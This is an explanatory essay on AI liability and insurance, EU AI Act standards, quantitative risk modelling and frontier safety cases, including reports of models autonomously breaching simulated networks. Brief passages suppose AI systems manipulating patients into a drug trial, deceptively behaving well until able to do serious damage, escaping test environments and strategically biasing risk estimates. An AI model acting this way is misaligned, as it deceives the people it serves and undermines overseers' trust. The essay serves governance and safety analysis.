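Neither insurance nor ordinary damages can deal with a disaster that would bankrupt both the developer and its insurer. For such disasters, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. In his example, an AI system manipulates patients into joining a drug trial, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The court would make the company pay for those injuries, plus punitive damages for the risk of far worse harm that the system's behaviour revealed.

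If a catastrophe would cost H, and N near misses happen for every catastrophe, the developer should pay H/N for each near miss. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. With 1,000 near misses for each disaster of that size, the charge would be $16 billion per near miss, which a large developer could pay. With only ten, it would be $1.6 trillion, and the threat would lose most of its deterrent effect. Weil acknowledges this limit. A deceptive system that behaved well until it could do serious damage might cause no near misses.

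American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages. If the patients in Weil's example had suffered $10 million of harm, a $16 billion award would be 1,600 times that amount. Some states, including California, also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages. In those states the developer would have to pay the award itself, so its insurer would have no reason to reflect that risk in the premium.

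### AIUC-1 and its customers

AIUC has tried to build inspection into insurance from the start. Its customers must meet a standard, AIUC-1, that covers areas such as security, privacy, reliability and harmful output. An auditor reviews each customer's controls, and testers try to make its AI agent fail. This process resembles the early electrical laboratory's testing much more than a cyber insurer's questionnaire.

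A certificate shows that an agent passed, but not whether the company fixed anything to pass or would have made the same fixes anyway. To show that AIUC-1 had changed a customer's practice, AIUC would need to publish the first test results, the fixes that followed and the later failure rate. In December 2025, Trout himself thought it was too early to tell how this kind of AI insurance affects companies' caution.

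Certified companies may also be unusually careful and want to reassure corporate buyers. Companies that can't pass certification may go to another insurer or do without insurance. Riedenstein hopes that insurers' refusal to cover AI will push such companies towards better standards. CSIS is less hopeful about what it calls "regulating by withdrawal", because an insurer that excludes AI sets no standard for companies to meet.

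### What evidence would settle the dispute?

A fall in claims wouldn't on its own show whether Trout or the sceptics are right, because claims would fall if insurers prevented accidents, but also if their lawyers defeated more lawsuits. Catastrophes are too rare to measure insurers' effect on safety. Researchers could instead count smaller failures per million tasks, such as agents escaping a test environment or breaking into a computer system, using logs that an outsider has checked.

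The best test would come if a legislature required insurance only from developers above a certain size. Researchers could then compare failure rates for developers just above and just below the threshold, before and after the law took effect, much as Yin and colleagues compared fuel tanks. Trout would be right if the insured developers' agents failed less often, with the largest drop where insurers had inspected and demanded changes. If those developers lost fewer lawsuits but their agents failed as often as before, Schwarcz and Wolff would be right.

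## Can standards bodies write AI standards that work, and in time?

Insurers and regulators that inspect an AI system need something to check it against. In most industries they use technical standards, which manufacturers, testers, officials and users write in committees. The EU's AI Act depends heavily on such standards, but the committee responsible missed two deadlines in 2025, which was one reason legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI. By October 2026 only one standard in the set had gained legal effect, and it sets out procedures for companies without limiting how often their systems may go wrong.

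### How a committee writes a standard

Nearly every country has a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain. These bodies send delegations to the international organisations ISO and IEC, and the European ones also belong to CEN and CENELEC, Europe's main standards organisations. A company or charity that wants a say in the standards usually has to go through its own country's body.

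A standard meant to support an EU law normally goes through five stages:

1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements to cover.
2. Experts from the national bodies draft the text in working groups. They look for consensus, which in standards work means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point. It does not mean unanimity.
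3. In a public enquiry, the national bodies circulate the draft, collect comments from anyone interested and vote on whether it can go forward.
4. The drafters revise the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on it.
5. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation gives a harmonised standard its legal effect. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden to the authorities, who must prove that the company does not comply. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance another way. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985, with legislators writing the "essential requirements" and standards bodies supplying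 the technical detail.

### Limits for products, procedures for companies

Some standards set a measurable limit for a product. Under the European cement standard, EN 197-1, cement of strength class 42.5 must withstand a pressure of at least 42.5 megapascals after 28 days. To test this, laboratories make small mortar bars to a fixed recipe and crush them. Two competent laboratories should get nearly the same result, and the buyer doesn't need to know how the cement company is run.

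A management system standard sets out how a company should organise its work. ISO 9001, the best-known example, requires a company to set quality objectives, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct mistakes, but the company decides how good the product should be. Two makers of CV-sorting software could both meet ISO 9001 even if one aims to wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants and the other accepts 10%.

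The main international standards for AI risk are mostly procedural. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, and consider 38 controls listed in an annex. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on one of these tasks, the impact assessment. It covers when to do an assessment, whose interests to consider and what to record, but it contains no requirements.

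NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four parts: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out the context and who could be harmed), measure, and manage. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, and NIST does not certify anyone. Some legislators have given the framework legal weight. Texas, for example, offers companies a defence under its AI law if they substantially follow NIST's version for generative AI. AIUC-1, the insurance-linked standard for AI agents, is closer to a product standard than the NIST framework because it requires tests of the agent itself.

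### What a certificate shows

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor reads its records, interviews staff and checks that the required procedures exist and that people seem to follow them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year, and covers only the activities it names.

Anthropic obtained a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, in January 2025. A customer can infer from it that the company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and reviews them regularly. The certificate does not show that a particular Claude model is hard to misuse, because the standard sets no threshold that models must meet.

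A medical device scandal shows the risk of relying on such certificates. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse for years. The company was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone, which it hid before announced inspections. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after several hundred thousand women had received the company's implants.

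Honest companies may get more out of the procedures. In a 2010 study, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters grew faster afterwards, and their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall. Because companies chose whether to adopt the standard, some of the difference may exist because the adopters were already better managed.

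### Europe's missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked it for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The request came a year before legislators adopted the AI Act, so the first drafts had to follow a law that was still changing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due in April 2025 |
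| February 2025 | Commission officials review all the drafts and find several kinds of fault |
| June 2025 | With the first deadline missed, the Commission amends the request and sets a new one, August 2025 |
| October 2025 | With the second deadline missed, CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures and aim for the end of 2026; the first draft enters its public enquiry |
| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management and logging enter their enquiries |
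| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk duties, enters into force |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. Working groups could still comment on the drafts before the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC described the measures as temporary.

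The changes were controversial inside the committee. Adam Leon Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the committee's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. Skipping the vote probably matters less than postponing the response to comments. Under the October decision, drafters address comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A consumer group could therefore point out a real flaw, and companies could still rely on the flawed text, with a presumption of conformity, until the next version appears.

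In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start only once standards or other support were available, with final dates in case these never came. Parliament and the member states instead adopted those final dates as fixed start dates, 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fixed dates have at least one advantage over the original proposal, under which companies with employees on the standards committee might have delayed their duties by prolonging the drafting.

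### The drafts in late 2026

The first finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. It covers the procedures that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI systems, such as design control, documentation and monitoring after sale. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

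The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the rest of the requested standards were still in development that month. Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists 18 of the committee's documents as published and 35 as in development, but many of these fall outside the Commission's request. One of the published standards sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists.

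The logging draft entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*. Germany's comment period for the risk management draft ran until 11 November, which left seven weeks to meet the end-of-year target.

EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the risk management and logging standards take as long, the Commission will cite them around May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. That would be soon enough legally, but it would leave little time for a small company that has to redesign its records and testing. A draft that attracts serious objections would take longer.

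Most providers of listed systems will be able to assess themselves even if the standards are late, but they will be less certain that a regulator will accept their methods. Late standards affect makers of biometric systems more, because they can avoid an outside check only if they apply harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Makers of connected radio equipment were in a similar position until 2025. Smith writes that nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessment until the EU harmonised a cybersecurity standard.

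The AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards fail. In early 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### Why were the standards late?

JTC 21 is unusually large. Smith counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published by the trade union confederation ETUC, reports that about 200 people registered for one meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Each additional interest represented brings more comments to resolve.

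But small committees working on familiar products run late too. Smith points out that the revision of the cement standard has gone on for more than a decade, and that standards for medical devices and machinery have also been delayed. The Commission evidently thinks the system itself is slow, since it proposed reforms to speed it up in October 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

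The lack of settled measurements is a more specific problem. Standards writers normally record what good practitioners already do, and engineers were testing cement by crushing mortar long before anyone wrote EN 197-1. Smith writes that for parts of the AI Act, the regulator asked for standards where no state of the art existed. For example, to check the robustness of CV-sorting software, a tester can reword a CV without changing its content and see whether the applicant's ranking changes. But experts have not agreed which rewordings to try, how many to try, or how large a change in ranking is acceptable.

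The European Commission told the Ombudsman that a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should contain reproducible tests. When officials applied the Commission's checklist to the draft AI standards in February 2025, they found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. A committee could agree on vague wording quickly, but the Commission would have good reason to refuse to cite the resulting standard.

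The AI Act also asks engineers to protect fundamental rights. In a reply to a campaign group, the European Commission (2025) conceded that putting such rights into a product safety law might be a new challenge for standards. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. As an example with invented numbers, suppose software flags benefit claims for fraud checks, and a committee wants it to treat two groups equally.

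| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Honest claims flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The software catches the same share of fraud in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable. Yet an honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when groups have different underlying rates, an imperfect system cannot equalise all these measures at once. Someone has to decide which inequality to accept, and that is a political choice that engineers have no special qualification to make.

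The drafters could not simply adopt an international standard either. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because it defines "risk" differently from the AI Act. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include its profits. In the Act, risk is the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people outside the company.

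A comparison inside JTC 21 suggests that the subject matter was the main cause of delay. The same working group was responsible for the quality management and risk management standards. It finished the quality management standard, which could build on decades of experience with ISO 9001, while the risk management standard was still open for comment five months later. Committee size or obstruction by members alone should have delayed both drafts about equally.

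### Who sits on the committee?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated JTC 21. It argued that the Commission should make the committee disclose its minutes and its members' affiliations. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the committee would have to make broad discretionary choices about rights as well as technical ones. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

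Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that, by its own count, 55% of the committee's members came from companies and consultancies. But the Commission cited a questionnaire by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be roughly right if some consultants called themselves independent. The Commission could not settle this because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

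The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that its own expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, and that applying the same rule to JTC 21 would remove AI providers, who have much of the technical knowledge. This is a fair reason to let providers take part, but a much weaker reason to keep the names of participants' employers secret.

Consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses take part with the help of EU grants, and a representative of small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. But the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process are still obstacles for them. A large company can more easily pay someone to attend meetings for three years.

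The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration by the Commission, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Her decision concerned the Commission's supervision, so it doesn't settle whether companies slowed or weakened the drafts, and outsiders can't check this without public minutes.

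### The faster route for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards for the AI Act cover high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to chair the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose models, including frontier models. They began in September 2024, published three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, about two months late but three weeks before model providers' duties took effect.

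| | Standards for high-risk AI | Code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first finished text | 38 months from the Commission's request | Just over nine months |
| Who wrote it | Hundreds of experts from national bodies | 13 appointed experts |
| Are their names and affiliations public? | Generally not | Yes |
| Outside comment | Public enquiry through national bodies | Around 1,000 participants could comment |
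| Who approves the text | National bodies, then the Commission | The appointed experts, then the Commission and member states |
| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity once cited | A recognised way to show compliance, without that presumption |

The code was faster partly because its drafters could overrule objections after hearing them. They also wrote for a few companies, whereas the standards have to suit thousands of providers in fields from education to policing. So the comparison does not prove that appointed experts could have written the high-risk standards in nine months.

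The code's authors were named, which made them easier to hold to account, but participants had no vote. Corporate Europe Observatory objected here too, arguing that model developers had better access to the authors than civil society did. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

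The code was drafted quickly and left some questions for later. Fifteen months after it appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) to clarify a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. The commitment draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and separates four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report adds a detailed checklist of the kind a standards committee would normally argue over before publication.

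By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but it had started to enforce the underlying duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A code without a presumption of conformity was evidently useful enough to begin with, and a regulator could revise it more easily than a standard when the models change.

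### Vocabulary, procedures and limits

Standards writers have done reasonably well with vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines more than 100 AI terms, and CEN and CENELEC have adopted it in Europe. JTC 21 is preparing a guide to how its standards fit together and what their key terms mean, though StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* says that following the guide will bring no presumption of conformity. The dispute over "risk" shows why agreed definitions matter. Two companies can both report that they have assessed their risks when one studied harm to applicants and the other studied harm to its own reputation.

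Standards bodies have also managed to agree on procedures. EN 18286 gives an inspector specific things to check, such as a record of who approved a design change. Nobody can yet say whether it makes high-risk systems safer, because the duties it supports do not apply until December 2027.

The main gap is the lack of limits on acceptable risk. The draft risk management standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The code of practice likewise makes frontier developers define their own criteria. Whether regulators could set numerical thresholds, as they do for reactors, remains an open question. A careful provider and a careless one could therefore follow the same procedure and release systems with very different error rates.

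Committees have good reason not to put a single error limit in a general standard, because an error rate that is tolerable in software that sorts job applications may be unacceptable in software that helps police identify suspects. They could instead set limits for particular uses, once testers agree on how to measure errors in those uses.

Face recognition has come closest to having an AI standard that works. NIST runs many companies' algorithms on the same sets of photographs and counts how often they wrongly match photographs of two different people. In 2019 it found that for many algorithms the rate of false matches differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. ISO and IEC published a standard method for measuring such differences in 2024, so a regulator could now set a limit on them. Face recognition is easier to test because the task is narrow and testers know which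 photographs show the same person. Nobody has a comparable fixed test for the misuse of a frontier model.

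## Do nuclear and aviation risk methods work for AI?

Regulators of nuclear reactors and aircraft set numerical limits on risk, and engineers have to show by calculation that a design meets them. For AI, standards writers have mostly left acceptable risk undefined. Researchers have adapted the engineers' calculations to frontier models, and the results can help people compare dangers and precautions. But the calculations cannot yet show that a model's risk is below a limit, because too many of the inputs are guesses.

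Engineers also write safety cases, and frontier developers have begun to do something similar. One of the most detailed templates for AI is based on the argument that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm by hacking. By late 2026 that argument no longer held for OpenAI's strongest models.

### An event tree for a reactor

Probabilistic risk assessment is a calculation of how often accidents will happen, built from the chains of events that lead to them. A common tool is the event tree, which starts with something going wrong and follows what happens as each barrier works or fails. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply once in 25 years on average, or 0.04 times a year (the plant's numbers are invented). It has three ways to keep the core cool:

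- Two diesel generators, either of which is enough. Each fails to start 5% of the time, so if their failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time.
- A steam-driven pump, which fails 5% of the time.
- Staff, who fail to restore power in time in 20% of cases.

| What happens after the power loss | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| A generator starts | 0.04 × 0.9975 | 0.0399 |
| Both generators fail, pump works | 0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.95 | 0.000095 |
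| Generators and pump fail, staff restore power | 0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.000004 |
| Everything fails and the core is damaged | 0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.000001 |

Core damage from this cause should therefore happen about once in a million years. Engineers draw similar trees for fires, burst pipes and other starting events, and add up the results. The American nuclear regulator compares the total with a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation, so this cause would contribute 1% of the benchmark rate. Engineers often get the failure rate of each barrier from a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the faults that could cause it.

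*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two other limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

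The reactor example's weak point is its assumption that the generators fail independently. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, such as a flood, the chance of losing both rises from 0.25% to about 0.7%, and core damage becomes nearly three times as likely. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi left only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators working.

Even in nuclear power, the method has a mixed record. Its first large-scale use, the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, estimated one case of serious core damage per 20,000 years of reactor operation, which proved less accurate than insurers' premiums. By the end of 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, and five had suffered severe core damage. Not all of them were of the type studied, but the estimate still looks optimistic. The study was better at ranking dangers. It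 gave unusual weight to small leaks and operator mistakes, and the Three Mile Island accident four years later involved both.

### From reactors to language models

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out one of the most detailed adaptations to frontier models. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a research organisation. They define risk as the frequency of an event that starts a chain, multiplied by the probability that the chain runs to its end and by the resulting harm. Insurers' catastrophe models have a similar structure. The method has six steps:

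1. **Choose scenarios.** Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For hacking, their lists gave 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they picked a representative few.
2. **Break each scenario into parts.** For misuse, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a success.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI,** mainly from past incidents.
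4. **Choose benchmarks,** which are standard sets of test tasks. They should be relevant to the scenario, and hard enough that the best models still fail many of the tasks.
5. **Ask experts how AI changes each part.** The experts estimate what an attacker could do with a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, but usually fails at harder ones.
6. **Combine the answers** into a range for the yearly damage.

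Step 5 is an example of expert elicitation, a formal procedure that nuclear engineers also use to get probability estimates from specialists when data are lacking. Each expert first gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. The group then discusses the answers, and everyone estimates again in private. The researchers repeat this for about five levels of task difficulty to get a curve that links benchmark results to risk. Suppose experts put an attacker's chance of breaking into a network at 30% with a model that solves only easy tasks and 60% with one that solves the hardest. For a model halfway up the scale, the estimate would be about 45%. An analyst can then read the estimate for a new model off the curve without consulting the experts again.

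For step 6, the researchers use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect which others. If an attack works only when every stage succeeds, they multiply the stages' probabilities, as in the event tree. If an attacker has two independent ways in, with probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 30% when p = 20% and q = 12.5%. A computer then runs the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from the experts' ranges.

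In a small test of the review process, the researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. This shows that he noticed large errors, but it doesn't show that the other nine values were right.

A single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely followed those of one of the two human groups they compared it with, and the two groups' estimates differed from each other. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine types of cyberattack, using both human and simulated experts. It reports that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and wider in reach, for reasons that vary by type of attack.

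### A misuse scenario, worked through

Suppose a regulator wants to know how much damage criminals would do each year if they used a new AI model to attack medium-sized companies and demand ransoms. It has set a limit of $1 billion on that damage. Three experts agree on the risk without AI but disagree on how the model would change it. All the numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
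|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 25 | 40 | 75 |
| Chance of getting in | 30% | 35% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 40% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then causing a loss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$60 million** | **$87.5 million** | **$360 million** | **$3.04 billion** |

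The experts' estimates differ by at most a factor of three on any line, but expert C's total is about 35 times expert A's. After subtracting the $60 million in damage that criminals would cause without AI from each total, expert C's estimate of the damage due to AI is more than 100 times expert A's.

Whether the model passes also depends on how the regulator combines the answers. The middle estimate is $360 million, well under the $1 billion limit, but the average is $1.16 billion. Murray and colleagues give each expert equal weight in their simulation. With this method, if these three experts were certain of their own numbers, there would be a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit. The regulator would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

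The calculation is more useful for showing which disagreement matters. If expert C accepted expert B's figures for groups and attempts but kept the rest of their own, the estimate would fall to $810 million, below the limit. The regulator would therefore learn more from studying how many criminals would adopt the model than from testing again how well it hacks.

### What the estimates leave out

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who build these risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which Murray co-authored, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It points out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can mostly identify in advance how a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor, whose parts have fixed jobs, but not for a frontier model.

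Leaving out scenarios makes a risk estimate too low, as when an analyst models nine kinds of attack and omits a tenth. For this reason, workshop participants thought that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on risk. If that lower bound is above a regulator's limit, the regulator has good reason to act. If it is below the limit, the regulator has learned very little, but a developer would want to rely on that result.

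The second problem is the assumption of independence. Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models make this assumption and that it is "rarely justified", because AI abilities tend to improve together. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a new AI model is equally likely to be weak, with a 10% chance of success at each stage, or strong, with a 90% chance. On average each stage succeeds half the time, so an analyst who treats the stages as independent gets 12.5% for the whole attack. The correct figure is 36.5%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the model is strong.

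Murray and colleagues avoid part of this error. Their experts estimate each stage assuming that the earlier stages succeeded and that the model has a given level of skill. But they do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. They also concede that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, which probably understates the risk when rare disasters cause most of the damage. They would model such disasters separately.

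Operators test diesel generators regularly, so nuclear engineers know how often one fails to start. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record of use, so nobody has a comparable failure rate for them.

The final answer is also hard to check, because the AI catastrophes that these risk models are meant to predict haven't happened. Language models that simulate experts can't solve this problem, because their estimates of the danger from language models reflect their training data. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models might bias their estimates strategically.

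Most frontier developers use capability thresholds instead of these calculations, such as whether a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues call these thresholds a proxy for risk because they leave out who would attack and how well the targets are defended. Some developers also measure only the risk a new model adds to what is already available. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the total risk ends up 2.6 times as high as at the start.

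European rules allow all of this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term. Developers can report a result as vague as "moderate".

Workshop participants still supported quantitative modelling, but favoured building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might disagree widely about yearly damage but agree that one precaution prevents more of it than another. That agreement would be enough for a company to decide which precaution to pay for first. The Reactor Safety Study proved most useful in roughly this way.

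### An event tree for a benefits office

Systems that make decisions about people fit an event tree better. Suppose software handles 100,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly recommends refusal for 2% of them. Caseworkers miss half of these mistakes, and 80% of the people wrongly refused do not appeal. The tree gives 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 800 people a year who lose money they are owed, even if every appeal succeeds. These numbers are invented, but an office could measure each one by reviewing a random sample of claims.

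The barriers are not independent here either. Caseworkers who trust the software check less carefully, and an applicant who can't tell why she was refused is less likely to appeal. The office should therefore measure how often caseworkers catch mistakes while using the software, rather than rely on a figure from before the office adopted it. Numerical estimates capture some other harms poorly, and Ziosi and colleagues include discrimination among them.

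### How a safety case works

Britain made offshore oil and gas operators write safety cases after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, the operator has to argue from evidence that its own installation is safe enough, not just show that it followed a general rulebook. A risk calculation can be part of the evidence.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk from hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), use an inability argument, that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. They chose it because it is the simplest kind and because developers already relied on it, often implicitly.

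The argument starts from a broad claim and breaks it into narrower ones until a test can settle each of them:

| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the easiest ways the model could help an attacker | Earlier research, expert advice | Attackers find an easier way |
| The chosen hacking exercises are a fair substitute for real attacks | Expert judgement, trials with people | Real networks differ from the exercises |
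| With the model's help, a beginner still does worse than a trained apprentice | Test results | Testers gave the model poor tools or too little computing time |
| The developer will notice new kinds of attack and respond | Monitoring and a written plan for revising the case | An attack spreads before anyone responds |

Much of the argument depends on the first claim. Goemans and colleagues look at the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The third column lists reasons the evidence might not support the claim, which safety engineers call defeaters, so that reviewers know what to check.

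Goemans and colleagues did not give a numerical risk limit because they thought that linking test scores to one would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver at the time. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried to put a number on confidence in a cyber inability argument of this kind and found it "challenging". Part of the difficulty is that small doubts about each claim add up. If a case needs ten independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 60% sure of the conclusion. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the reviewer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

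### Why the inability argument lapsed

An inability argument for one model does not carry over to its successor, and successors improve quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its previous estimate was eight months. Suppose a new model can handle tasks only a quarter as long as those that worry its developer. Models would close that gap in just over nine months at the newer rate, instead of 16 at the older one, perhaps before the developer has finished planning safeguards.

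In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

British tests supported this assessment. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to defeat one of the institute's simulated networks, but that network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in for the models to find.

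Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show that a customer could do the same with the public version. Switching them off is still the right way to test an inability argument, which is supposed to hold without safeguards.

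A developer might try to save the argument by moving the threshold. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which reports outside tests on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the "Elite" category. The developer might therefore still be able to defend a claim that the model cannot carry out elite attacks. But the template is based on the easiest attacks, because a model that fails at those will probably fail at harder ones too. Failing at elite attacks shows nothing about whether the model can carry out easier ones.

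The template was useful in one respect, because it stated in advance what kind of test result would defeat the argument. A developer who had used it would therefore have had to withdraw the claim and base the case on something else.

### From inability to safeguards

The obvious replacement is an argument that the model is capable of harm but its safeguards prevent it. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe how this could work in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*. Testers try to get past the safeguards and record how much effort it takes. The developer uses that figure to calculate how much the model would help attackers, and therefore how much risk remains.

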